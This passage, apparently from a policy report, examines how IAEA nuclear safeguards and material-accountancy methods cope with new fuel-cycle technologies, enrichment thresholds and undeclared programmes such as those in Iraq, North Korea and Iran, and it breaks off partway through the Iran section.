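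Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that this growth has undermined the case for the 20 per cent line. In their view, some uranium below the line is directly usable in a weapon, and regulators could overlook this only while research reactors held small amounts. A single power reactor may need hundreds or thousands of kilograms. They say generations of nuclear professionals came to believe that 20 per cent was the technical limit for weapon use, so there was little concern in 2018 when the US industry's lobby asked for more than a hundred tons of HALEU a year. Most reactor designers now favour 19.75 per cent.

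They wanted Congress to order a fresh review by weapons-laboratory experts, with independent experts checking the result. They also proposed limiting the enrichment of power-reactor fuel to below 10 to 12 per cent. Security-relevant quantities of uranium enriched above that limit would need the same protection against theft as weapon-usable uranium and plutonium.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It said the article underestimated existing safeguards and the difficulty of making a weapon from reactor fuel. It also objected that the proposed review had a predetermined conclusion, and argued that any new threshold should come through the IAEA, not from the United States alone.

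The 60-year record is weak evidence here because it comes from research reactors, and the dispute is about much larger amounts. The society's point about acting alone is stronger, because a limit in American law would bind American companies but leave Russia and China, the two established producers, free to sell fuel at 19.75 per cent.

The government was more guarded. Writing as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, Hruby (2025) said in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form. Her agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, and its own evaluations were largely classified. If she is right, no single enrichment percentage can separate safe fuel from dangerous fuel,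 though a single percentage is much easier for inspectors to check.

In a November 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel* (2025), Lyman cites the 1977 cable and the NRC's comments as grounds for an urgent international review of small reactors that need fuel enriched from 10 to just under 20 per cent. His call for an international review partly addresses the American Nuclear Society's complaint. The document is less decisive as evidence of where the threshold should be, because it shows that the US government once preferred 10 per cent but also that the NRC's staff saw no stated reason for that preference.

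### Neptunium and americium

The list of controlled materials is also partly a matter of choice. Reactors produce neptunium and americium as well as plutonium. The Statute's definitions did not include neptunium or americium, but both can undergo fission, and by the 1990s the IAEA was concerned that a state might separate them and use them in a weapon.

The Statute lets the Board of Governors add materials to those definitions. But under paragraph 112 of INFCIRC/153, a state whose agreement is already in force must accept an addition before it becomes binding on that state. Formally listing neptunium could therefore have left some states accounting for it and others not.

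After Board papers in 1998 and 1999, the IAEA set up a monitoring scheme for separated neptunium and americium instead of changing the legal definitions. It collects information on the two materials from the states concerned and checks that plants able to separate them are operating as declared. The IAEA has not set a significant quantity for either material. The scheme did not require a treaty amendment, but it provides less than the full accounting the IAEA applies to plutonium.

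### Natural facts and agreed numbers

Physics determines that plutonium-239 and uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, and that natural uranium has to be enriched or put through a reactor before it is any use in a bomb. Committees chose the 8-kilogram and 20 per cent thresholds and left neptunium off the list. Those decisions have been almost as stable as the physical facts, but largely because inspection budgets, national regulations and now reactor designs depend on them.

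The pacing objection applies more to some of the agreed numbers than to others. A threshold of training compute can start out right and go out of date. Critics of the plutonium value say that it was wrong from the start, and plutonium has not become more potent since 1977. The 20 per cent line for uranium falls somewhere between these two cases. Uranium has not changed, but the line made more sense when it was combined with Hafstad's cap and the fuel was going to a few research reactors.

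## Fuel-cycle technologies that strained nuclear accounting

Significant quantities are useful only if inspectors can find out how much nuclear material a plant holds. At a light-water reactor they mostly can, by counting fuel assemblies. Counting doesn't work at some other plants that engineers have built or designed, where the material is a gas, a hot liquid or hundreds of thousands of small balls. The IAEA could keep its definition of plutonium for all of these plants, but it needed new ways to measure the plutonium or to do without measuring it, and some of these methods are much weaker than others.

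### Gas centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form, so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One machine separates very little, so operators pipe many together in *cascades*.

Enrichment cascades are a problem for material accountancy because a plant's accounts can balance while the operator misuses it. If the operator brings in undeclared uranium, enriches it and removes all of it, nothing is missing from the declared stock, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) stays near zero. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, notes that a commercial centrifuge plant normally contains no weapon-usable uranium. The danger is that someone reconnects the machines to make some, or sends low-enriched uranium to a secret plant for further enrichment.

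Inspectors have to look at the cascades to rule out reconfiguration. Operators had good reasons to keep inspectors out, because a visitor who sees the machines may learn how to build them, and the designs were both commercial secrets and a proliferation risk. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements among governments and inspectorates, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a model approach for more than a decade.

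In November 1980 the six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes the aim as credible inspection that would protect sensitive information and limit the burden on operators. The participants did not agree on whether NPT safeguards were supposed to deal with undeclared material, but they agreed on specific technical measures in February 1983.

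Their solution was *limited-frequency unannounced access*. Inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, where they can weigh and sample the uranium going in and coming out. They can also make a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls each year. Limiting the visits reduces how much inspectors learn about the machines, and not announcing them makes it risky for the operator to rearrange the pipes between visits. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards*, the project concluded that this approach met the objectives of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and should apply equally to every country with the technology. Equal treatment also matters commercially, because no company wants to open its halls while a competitor keeps its own closed.

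The compromise gave the IAEA its first model approach for centrifuge plants, but disputes over access continued. In 2004, inspectors at Brazil's Resende plant found large parts of it behind walls and coverings. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement later that year (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*).

An inspection schedule that is adequate for one plant can also be too slow for a bigger one. In 2012 analysts estimated that Iran would need at least two to four months to produce a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium at its largest declared plant, which inspectors were visiting about every two weeks. Another estimate that year found that Iran could do it in two weeks with twelve times as many centrifuges. A fortnightly inspection might then come too late, even though the uranium and the definition of a significant quantity would be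 the same. Scheduled visits also don't cover plants that inspectors don't know about, and Iraq and Iran both pursued enrichment in secret.

### Laser enrichment

Laser enrichment uses light tuned to affect one isotope of uranium more than another. If it works well, each step separates the isotopes more than a centrifuge does, so a plant could be smaller and use less electricity. At a declared plant, inspectors would still measure uranium entering and leaving, and they would face much the same access problem as at centrifuge plants.

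The dispute is mainly about undeclared plants. Critics of laser enrichment feared that satellites and other means of detection would miss a small building with modest power needs. Supporters answered that the lasers are very hard to master, and that several countries had spent decades on them without producing a commercial plant. In 2010 the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, petitioned the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, to assess proliferation risks when licensing such technologies. The NRC rejected the petition in 2013.

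Both sides could be right, because a technology can be hard to develop and still be hard to detect once it exists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expects that countries with enrichment plants may want lasers for efficiency, while other countries could see them as a route to a covert weapons programme. Lasers would leave uranium as measurable as before, but they could weaken another of the six tests, difficulty of production. Enrichment is difficult partly because it takes a large plant that other countries notice.

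There is still little evidence from industry. The NRC licensed a laser plant in North Carolina in 2012, but Global Laser Enrichment never built it. In 2025 the company applied for a licence for a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and the NRC was still reviewing the application in early 2026. Even if the plant opens, the IAEA may never inspect it, because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state.

### Large reprocessing plants

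Reprocessing plants are the clearest case of an industry growing beyond what its material accounting could handle. The plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant, gives the basic arithmetic in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009).

Plutonium per year = 800,000 kg × 1% = 8,000 kg

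Measurement uncertainty = 8,000 kg × 1% = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

An error of 1 per cent, which would be acceptable for most industrial purposes, is ten times the amount that inspectors are trying to detect here.

Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, had set out the problem in 1990 in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington. Miller used an IAEA measure of the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect. Lyman gives it as 3.29 times the measurement uncertainty. The alarm threshold is 1.645σ, as in the invented plutonium plant earlier, and for a 95 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, a real loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ:

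E = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ = 3.29σ

With σ at 80 kilograms, the alarm threshold is about 132 kilograms and E is about 263. Miller calculated 246 kilograms for Rokkasho, more than 30 significant quantities, which implies slightly less plutonium in the fuel than assumed here. If someone took 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from it.

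Better instruments alone won't solve this, because detecting the loss of 8 kilograms with 95 per cent confidence from a yearly balance would require a σ of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium passing through. In 2006 Johnson acknowledged that even an uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent at Rokkasho would be far too large to meet the goal.

For a time the IAEA instead adjusted its goal to what measurement could realistically detect at each facility, and called this the "accountancy verification goal." The term no longer appeared in the agency's revised criteria in 1991. Lyman notes that some saw the removal as an attempt to raise standards, but thinks it could equally have been a way to hide how poor the results were.

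#### Weekly balances and surveillance

Miller's main technical proposal was to balance the accounts far more often, which specialists call *near-real-time accountancy*. If Rokkasho ran all year, about 154 kilograms of plutonium would pass through it each week. A 1 per cent error on that is about 1.5 kilograms, and the smallest detectable loss is 3.29 times the error, or about 5 kilograms. A weekly balance could therefore detect the sudden loss of 8 kilograms, although this simplified calculation leaves out errors in measuring what is still inside the equipment.

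Kuperman and colleagues estimate that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators would have to stop the plant, clean out the equipment and measure everything, and would then have almost no time to run it before the next inventory. In practice, they have to use instruments to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, which is less accurate. One such system at Rokkasho, designed for fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium, reportedly had a total uncertainty of 6 per cent.

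Slow theft is also harder to detect than sudden theft. Someone who takes 8 kilograms over a year needs only about 150 grams a week. If the weekly measurement errors are random, they partly cancel, and the year's uncertainty is about 11 kilograms. But if the instruments share a bias of 1 per cent, the errors add up, and the year's uncertainty is 80 kilograms again.

Because the accounts can't meet the goal, the IAEA adds other measures. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the systems at Rokkasho, including near-real-time accountancy, monitoring of the solutions in the tanks and an on-site laboratory. Operators of reprocessing plants have also put seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and some use cameras to watch spent fuel on its way into the process. Kuperman and colleagues consider these measures useful but no substitute for better accounting,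 since cameras and seals can't cover all the pipes, valves and pumps. They also object that the IAEA shares the Rokkasho laboratory with the operator, which could allow tampering. Johnson preferred to add random inspections at short notice.

#### What happened at real plants

In 2005 the operator of Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, discovered that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, or almost 24 significant quantities. The leak had gone on for about eight months before anyone noticed the discrepancy, and finding its source took another month. Euratom, which had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA, did not detect the leak either. Four years earlier, Euratom and the operator had jointly described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as "fully operational".

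Kuperman and colleagues conclude that even advanced safeguards cannot come close to the IAEA's standards. The case supports them on timing, because the operator noticed the missing plutonium far too late to stop a thief. But nobody had stolen the plutonium. It had leaked inside the plant, and the operator's safeguards department was the first to notice, while several safety detectors were malfunctioning. So the accounts did eventually work as a check on where the material was.

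At one of Japan's older facilities at Tokai, which made fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, powder gradually built up inside the *gloveboxes*, the sealed enclosures where staff handle the material. By 1994 the plant's MUF was about 69 kilograms. The instruments that measured this powder contributed to an overall uncertainty of around 15 per cent, or about 10 kilograms. Even if all of the missing plutonium was probably in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

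The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused. It agreed to shut down and recover the powder only after the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public. The work cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that the material unaccounted for (MUF) was below 10 kilograms, which could still have been more than a significant quantity.

In 2003, Japan admitted that the plutonium it had measured at its Tokai reprocessing plant was a cumulative 206 kilograms less than it estimated had arrived in spent fuel. It later attributed 106 kilograms of the gap to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to pieces of fuel cladding, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

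The IAEA has never accused Japan of blocking inspections to divert plutonium. These cases are therefore evidence of how well plutonium can be measured when the government cooperates. A hostile government would have more ways to hide a loss among the measurement errors. Nobody has yet tested the newer safeguards at full scale. Rokkasho was due to start commercial operation in 2016, but *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025) reports that it was still not fully operational. In August 2024, its owner expected to complete it in the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

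### Pyroprocessing

In conventional reprocessing, the dissolved fuel goes into an *accountancy tank*, where inspectors can work out the total plutonium from the volume of liquid and the analysis of a small sample. This is their first good measurement of how much plutonium has entered the process, and they can compare it with the reactor owner's estimate of how much was in the fuel.

*Pyroprocessing* separates spent fuel with molten salt and electric current, and it has no equivalent tank. The input is solid pieces of fuel. The middle of a fuel rod usually sits in a more intense part of the reactor than the ends, so the pieces contain different amounts of plutonium and a sample of a few may not represent the rest. Operators can calculate the plutonium from the reactor's history, but then one of the main terms in the balance that inspectors check is an estimate.

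Researchers have tried to measure the plutonium indirectly by counting neutrons, most of which come from curium, another element in spent fuel. If the ratio of plutonium to curium is known, the neutron count gives the amount of plutonium. The method fails if the two elements separate at some step, or if the ratio differs between pieces.

South Korea has long wanted to use pyroprocessing, and Findlay reports that the IAEA is preparing a safeguards approach in case it goes ahead. The plant may never be built, but the agency is spending scarce staff time on the approach now because starting after construction would be worse.

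### Molten salt reactors

In some *molten salt reactors*, the uranium or plutonium fuel is dissolved in the hot salt that carries away the heat. The fuel flows through pumps and pipes instead of staying in a sealed assembly. Operators can add fresh fuel while the reactor runs, and some designs also let them remove or separate material on site. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small experimental reactor of this kind from 1965 to 1969, and several companies now want to build commercial versions.

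*Safeguards Challenges for Molten Salt Reactors*, by Kovacic, Worrall and colleagues, explains why neither of the IAEA's usual methods fits these reactors. Item counting fails because there are no fuel assemblies to count. Inspectors have bulk methods for enrichment, fuel fabrication and conventional reprocessing plants, but they cannot apply them directly to an intensely radioactive liquid at 400 to more than 800 degrees Celsius. The liquid's composition also changes constantly as the reactor uses up some nuclear material and makes more, and some of the material can settle in the pipes or freeze. It helps inspectors that, where the salt contains little fissile material, a thief would have to remove a large volume to get a significant quantity.

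*Safeguards Material Control and Accountancy Considerations for Molten Salt Reactors* (Hogue and Dion, 2021) compares two ways to account for nuclear material. The operator can treat the reactor as a "black box", measuring what goes in and comes out while seals and cameras protect the inside, or can measure material throughout the process. The black box is closer to current practice, but inspectors need to know how much plutonium should come out, and the computer models that predict this are based on little operating data. Companies would also want to drain the salt as rarely as possible, perhaps once every few years, which is too seldom to detect a loss within one to three months. Measuring during operation can detect a loss sooner. Because the salt is well mixed, a small sample represents all of it, but the instruments have to survive the heat and radiation.

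#### The control-boundary study

In *Control Boundary Analysis for Liquid-Fueled Molten Salt Reactors*, Chirayath, DeGuire and colleagues (2025) tested whether inventories could work at all. The Oak Ridge team simulated four reactor designs, large and small, under three patterns of power output, and treated the simulated contents of each reactor as the true values. They then drew random values around these to represent an operator's computer predictions and instrument measurements, and compared the three sets.

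In one case, Chirayath and colleagues assumed errors of 8 per cent for the prediction and 5 per cent for the measurement. In a hypothetical reactor with 500 kilograms of plutonium in its salt, these would combine to an error of about 9.4 per cent, so the prediction and the measurement could easily differ by 47 kilograms with nothing missing. If both errors fell to 1 per cent, the typical difference would be about 7 kilograms, still close to a significant quantity. They found that errors of even a few per cent led to discrepancies of kilograms, which grew as plutonium built up. They think inventories might become practical if both errors drop below 1 per cent, but note that such accuracy is hard to reach even for today's reactors.

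Their alternative for the first such reactors is to monitor the openings instead of relying on the quantity inside. They draw a *control boundary* around the reactor and identify nine kinds of opening in it, including hatches, the staff airlock, gas and coolant lines, the sampling line and the lines for adding and removing fuel. Nuclear material should normally pass only through the sampling line and the two fuel lines, where the operator has to distinguish approved transfers from unapproved ones. Any nuclear material at the other six is a warning sign. Flow meters, scales, radiation detectors and tamper-indicating seals could help.

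This changes what safeguards do. The target is still plutonium and uranium, but inspectors would infer that nothing had left, without independently establishing how much there was. The approach suits the study's purpose better than the IAEA's. Chirayath and colleagues were designing controls for American regulators, who worry about theft from a plant whose government wants to prevent it. The IAEA has to consider that the government itself may be the thief, with time to interfere with the sensors or build a tenth opening. Its inspectors would therefore depend heavily on verifying the design and on equipment that only they control.

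### Pebbles and sealed cores

*Pebble-bed reactors* use solid fuel, but it is divided among hundreds of thousands of pebbles, each about the size of a tennis ball, that move through the core while the reactor operates. Kovacic and colleagues say the first question is "what constitutes an item?" An inspector could treat each pebble as an item, but Hogue and Dion think operators will more likely account for them by the container, before the pebbles enter the reactor and after they leave.

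Losing track of a few pebbles matters less than losing a fuel assembly. In China's HTR-PM reactor, each fresh pebble holds about 7 grams of uranium enriched to roughly 8.5 per cent, so a significant quantity, 75 kilograms of uranium-235, would take some 126,000 pebbles. A thief would also have to remove a lot of carbon to get at the uranium. The IAEA has some experience with pebble-bed reactors, from two in Germany and from cooperation with China, but none with molten salt reactors.

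In some proposed small reactors, by contrast, the fuel would hardly move. Their sealed cores would run for decades without refuelling, in some cases for 30 years. This would make it hard for a state to remove fuel unnoticed, but also hard for inspectors to check that the fuel was there. Inspectors would measure the fuel before the manufacturer sealed the core, then rely on seals and remote monitoring until the end of the core's life. If a seal broke or a monitor failed during that time, they couldn't simply open the reactor and measure the fuel again.

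The measurement might also have to happen in a different country from the reactor. In an interview with Mintz, Findlay described factories that would load the fuel before shipping the whole unit. Inspectors may not be able to travel with every shipment, and some reactors would go to remote places or sit on barges. The IAEA already faces a similar problem with permanent stores for spent fuel, which nobody is meant to enter again. The agency is considering seismic monitoring and laser-based systems to detect attempts to get in.

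### Fusion plants

A fusion power plant that runs on forms of hydrogen needs no uranium or plutonium, so under the usual rules the IAEA would have no nuclear material there to count. But fusion produces large numbers of neutrons, which can turn uranium or thorium into weapon-usable material. A state could in principle make such material by putting uranium or thorium into the plant.

Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, simulated this for ARC-class plants, a compact design with a layer of molten salt, the *blanket*, around the reaction chamber. They found that a state could produce a significant quantity in less than six months of full-power operation. These plants don't exist yet, and the result comes from a simplified model of one design. But the finding means that a plant could go from having no relevant material to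 having a bomb's worth between two annual inspections.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a fusion plant in this situation would resemble a reprocessing plant more than an ordinary reactor, and that inspections would have to be very frequent or continuous. The IAEA already lacks the resources to meet its goals at the few bulk plants it inspects. Ball and colleagues also think routine inspection would need a new legal basis, since safeguards normally follow the nuclear material. For comparison, more than four years passed between the start of the IAEA's investigation of Iran in 2002 and the first UN resolution that, by their account, found the country in non-compliance.

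But inspecting a fusion plant might be easier than inspecting Rokkasho. Ball and colleagues say that tamper-proof monitoring of the blanket would readily detect misuse. A reprocessing inspector has to find 8 missing kilograms among 8,000, while a fusion inspector would be looking for tonnes of added uranium or thorium where there should be almost none. Some of the salt's ingredients naturally contain traces of uranium, which complicates detection a little, but a purity limit would solve most of the problem. A 2012 analysis by the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston likewise found fusion less risky than fission, provided suitable safeguards were in place.

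### Safeguards by design and the IAEA's budget

In all these cases the controlled materials stayed the same, and the methods for measuring or containing them had to change. The pacing objection therefore applies to the inspectors' methods even where it fails against the treaty. (Fusion is a partial exception, since the legal trigger for inspection may be missing as well.)

The usual remedy is *safeguards by design*, which means planning for inspection while designing the plant. Before construction, an engineer can add a sampling port, a place for a camera or a measurable boundary between two process areas at little cost. Adding them to a radioactive plant later may be very expensive, as the $100 million clean-up at Tokai suggests. The IAEA has a safeguards-by-design project for small modular reactors and envisages model approaches for at least nine small or advanced reactor types.

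Cooperation from designers is harder to get. Findlay reports that some governments have trouble naming companies whose reactors could serve as test cases. Companies worry about revealing designs in a competitive market, although the IAEA has to keep the information confidential. Kuperman and colleagues add that the available instruments limit what early planning can achieve. At Rokkasho, for example, the IAEA worked on safeguards for 15 years, during design and construction, and still could not meet the detection goal.

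The nuclear industry at least changes slowly, which gives inspectors time to adapt. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor took 18 years to build, and Findlay expects the large reactors under construction in non-nuclear-weapon states to add only about 20 facilities to the IAEA's workload by the early 2030s, not counting India. Mass production of small reactors, if it happens at all, is unlikely before the 2030s.

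Money is a more immediate constraint. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget for 2024 and 2025 was about €168 million a year. From 2019 to 2023 it grew by 12.5 per cent while prices in the euro area rose by 17.6 per cent, a real cut of around 4 per cent. Yet inspectors carried out 2,324 inspections in 2023, up from 1,962 in 2012. The regular budget for 2025 left unfunded more than €10 million of safeguards instruments and services and about €550,000 of work on new safeguards approaches, which new reactor types require. The IAEA usually gets voluntary contributions for such items, but it can't use them to fill the regular safeguards posts it has had to freeze.

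Findlay thinks a large increase in the regular budget is unlikely, and warns that the United States, one of the most generous supporters, may give less. Findlay suggests that countries building their first reactors contribute to a fund to cover the cost of safeguarding those reactors. Russia and China, which are building many reactors at home and exporting some, would also pay more.

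## Undeclared nuclear material and facilities

Material accountancy can detect missing material only if that material was recorded in the first place. NPT safeguards are meant to cover undeclared material as well, but for about twenty years the IAEA mostly checked what governments had declared. Because of Iraq's secret enrichment programme, member states now ask the IAEA to verify the "correctness and completeness" of declarations, meaning that the reported figures are right and nothing is left out.

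### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year and checked the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors. They found it in order each time, including in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

Iraq was meanwhile enriching uranium at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a second plant at Ash Sharqat. It used electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped because it took so much electricity and labour. Inspectors and export-control officials were not looking for it, and Western intelligence agencies largely missed it. Part of the uranium came from Iraqi phosphate rock, and safeguards accounts exclude uranium at that early stage. Some of the secret work went on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings inspectors did not routinely enter.

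The programme was discovered because Iraq lost a war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons material and gave the IAEA the power to search anywhere in the country. That June, acting on intelligence from a defector and American satellites, inspectors photographed trucks carrying parts of the separation equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. By then, Tarmiya had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium.

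Uranium was still a suitable target for safeguards, since the secret plants handled the same material that inspectors were measuring a short drive away. But the IAEA lacked a reason to look at Tarmiya and a practical way to get in.

Iraq also planned to divert nuclear material it had declared to inspectors. After a senior official defected in 1995, the government admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash effort to extract uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors would have discovered the loss on their next visit, but Iraq was counting on having months before then.

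### Changes that needed no new treaty

The IAEA's Board of Governors first used powers it already had. In 1992 it reaffirmed that the IAEA could demand a *special inspection* at a place the state had not declared. It also required states to submit design information earlier. Under the original rule, a state normally had to describe a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build almost the whole plant in secret. The revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the government decides to build or authorises construction. When an exile group revealed Iran's unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Iran had not accepted the revision and argued that it did not yet have to declare the site.

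North Korea was an early test of the other tools. It declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign. Dust that inspectors wiped from surfaces at the plant pointed to several campaigns, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs, which the Board saw in February 1993, showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. The IAEA asked for a special inspection and North Korea refused. Detecting the discrepancy did not stop North Korea from later expelling the inspectors, announcing its withdrawal from the treaty and testing a bomb in 2006.

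Environmental sampling can detect secret programmes because an enrichment plant sheds telltale particles whatever type of machine it uses, but inspectors have to collect the samples in the right building. Commercial satellite images help them choose the building but show little of what is inside.

### The Additional Protocol

Other changes needed the consent of each state, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol. A state that brings one into force has to tell the IAEA much more than where its nuclear material is. It must describe:

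- every building on a nuclear site, including those that contain no nuclear material
- research on the fuel cycle, even if the researchers use no nuclear material
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants
- factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts
- exports of listed equipment, and its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

Inspectors can then ask for *complementary access*, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another purpose. They may look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors. The Protocol forbids them to check all the new information "mechanistically or systematically", so complementary access is meant for spot checks and for resolving questions. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but if the state cannot provide access there, it need only make every reasonable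 effort to satisfy the IAEA another way. For commercially or militarily sensitive places, a state can arrange *managed access*, for example by covering equipment or closing off part of a room.

The pacing objection partly applies to the equipment lists. A list of the machines a secret programme would need can become outdated, unlike the IAEA's definition of plutonium, which applies however the plutonium is made. The 1997 list includes electromagnetic separators, which hardly anyone had been watching for before Iraq. The drafters therefore let the Board amend the lists on expert advice. Changes take effect after four months, and states do not have to renegotiate their agreements.

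South Korea's Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, its government told the IAEA that scientists had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. The amount had no military importance, but the Protocol's wider declarations are meant to prompt such disclosures. In 2019, while Iran was applying its Protocol provisionally, inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, an undeclared site near Tehran, and found particles of processed uranium.

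### Judging the state as a whole

To combine the information it was collecting about factories, research and trade, the IAEA developed the *state-level concept*, which it describes in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Analysts work out the routes a particular country could take to weapon-usable material, given its plants and skills, and concentrate inspections on those routes. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, they have to look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

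By 2014 the IAEA had tailored approaches for 53 states, all of which had a Protocol and a clean assessment. Some governments were suspicious of this approach. Russia in particular worried that officials would treat countries differently because of subjective judgments or tips from rival intelligence services. After six technical meetings with member states in 2014, the IAEA promised uniform procedures and said that accountancy would remain at the core of its work. The critics had a point, because deciding whether a country's research and imports add up to a weapons programme takes more judgment than counting fuel assemblies, and analysts can reasonably disagree. But if inspectors had looked only at declared stocks, they could have missed a secret weapons programme, as they had in Iraq.

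### Why the Protocol is still voluntary

The IAEA reported that 144 states had a Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 had comprehensive agreements. The others were the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose Protocols serve narrower purposes. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, stated in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had brought Protocols into force that year. That brings the total to at least 146. Tonga has also decided to conclude one, according to *The conclusion of safeguards agreements and of additional protocols* (2026) by Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

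The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024. Most have little nuclear industry. Long-standing exceptions include Brazil and Egypt, which have significant programmes or plans.

States can legally decline the Protocol because Article III of the NPT only obliges them to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, and an agreement on the 1972 model satisfies it. The Protocol is a separate treaty, and the NPT's members agreed at their 2010 conference that joining it is each state's sovereign decision. Making it compulsory would mean amending the NPT, or at least persuading the holdouts that their existing obligation now includes it. Brazil objects to new burdens on countries without nuclear weapons while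 those with them fail to disarm, and Egypt points to Israel, which has never joined the NPT. Exporters apply some pressure. Since 2011, the main group of nuclear suppliers has made a Protocol a condition for buying enrichment or reprocessing technology, though it accepts an alternative that suits Brazil and Argentina.

The IAEA also needs a Protocol in force to reach its *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in a country, declared or not, remains in peaceful activities. Without one, it can normally draw that conclusion only about declared material. According to the EU, the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states by June 2026 and was still evaluating 63 more.

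### Baker's review of the track record

Baker reviewed how well verification had worked in nuclear non-proliferation, American-Russian arms limits and test bans. The strongest widely used system in each area had "zero known major failures". For non-proliferation, that system is a comprehensive agreement combined with an Additional Protocol. At most a few serious violations were known to have been attempted under these systems, and the verifiers detected all of them. Comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly failed to reveal undeclared facilities, but in each case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before the country had a bomb.

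Baker's explanation is that the older system was designed to focus on declared facilities. To find undeclared ones, the IAEA relies heavily on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and better satellites. The Protocol makes it much easier politically to follow up a tip, because an inspector can routinely request complementary access, whereas demanding a special inspection amounts to a public accusation. The cases above fit this account fairly well. Outside intelligence led inspectors to the sites in Iraq and North Korea, and Syria's secret reactor became public only after Israel bombed it in 2007.

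The record is nevertheless weaker evidence than "zero failures" suggests, mainly because nobody can count a violation that remains secret. The numbers are also so small that a system that missed half of all attempts would have a one in eight chance of catching three out of three. Baker also drew the track record mostly from reports by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the IAEA, and the IAEA was partly describing its own performance.

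Self-selection also makes the comparison harder. States choose whether to accept a Protocol, and a government planning a secret plant has a reason to refuse. North Korea and Syria had no Protocol when their programmes came to light, Iran never ratified the one it signed, and Libya signed only after it had agreed to give up its weapons programme. So some of the difference between the two systems probably comes from which countries are in each, rather than from the inspectors' powers.

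Large secret nuclear weapons programmes tend to come out eventually, through defectors, changes of government or a test explosion. No state with an Additional Protocol in force has been exposed in this way since the first Protocols took effect in the late 1990s. That makes it unlikely that safeguards have missed many such programmes in these states, but it is much weaker evidence against programmes that are recent or small, or that stop short of a bomb.

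### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a different kind of problem, because the inspectors knew about most of the material and then lost sight of it. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of 4 June, Director General Rafael Grossi estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when Israel's attacks began on 13 June 2025. That included the 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and estimated the rest from Iran's information and plant operating records. If all of it was at 60 per cent, then in the IAEA's planning units:

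440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

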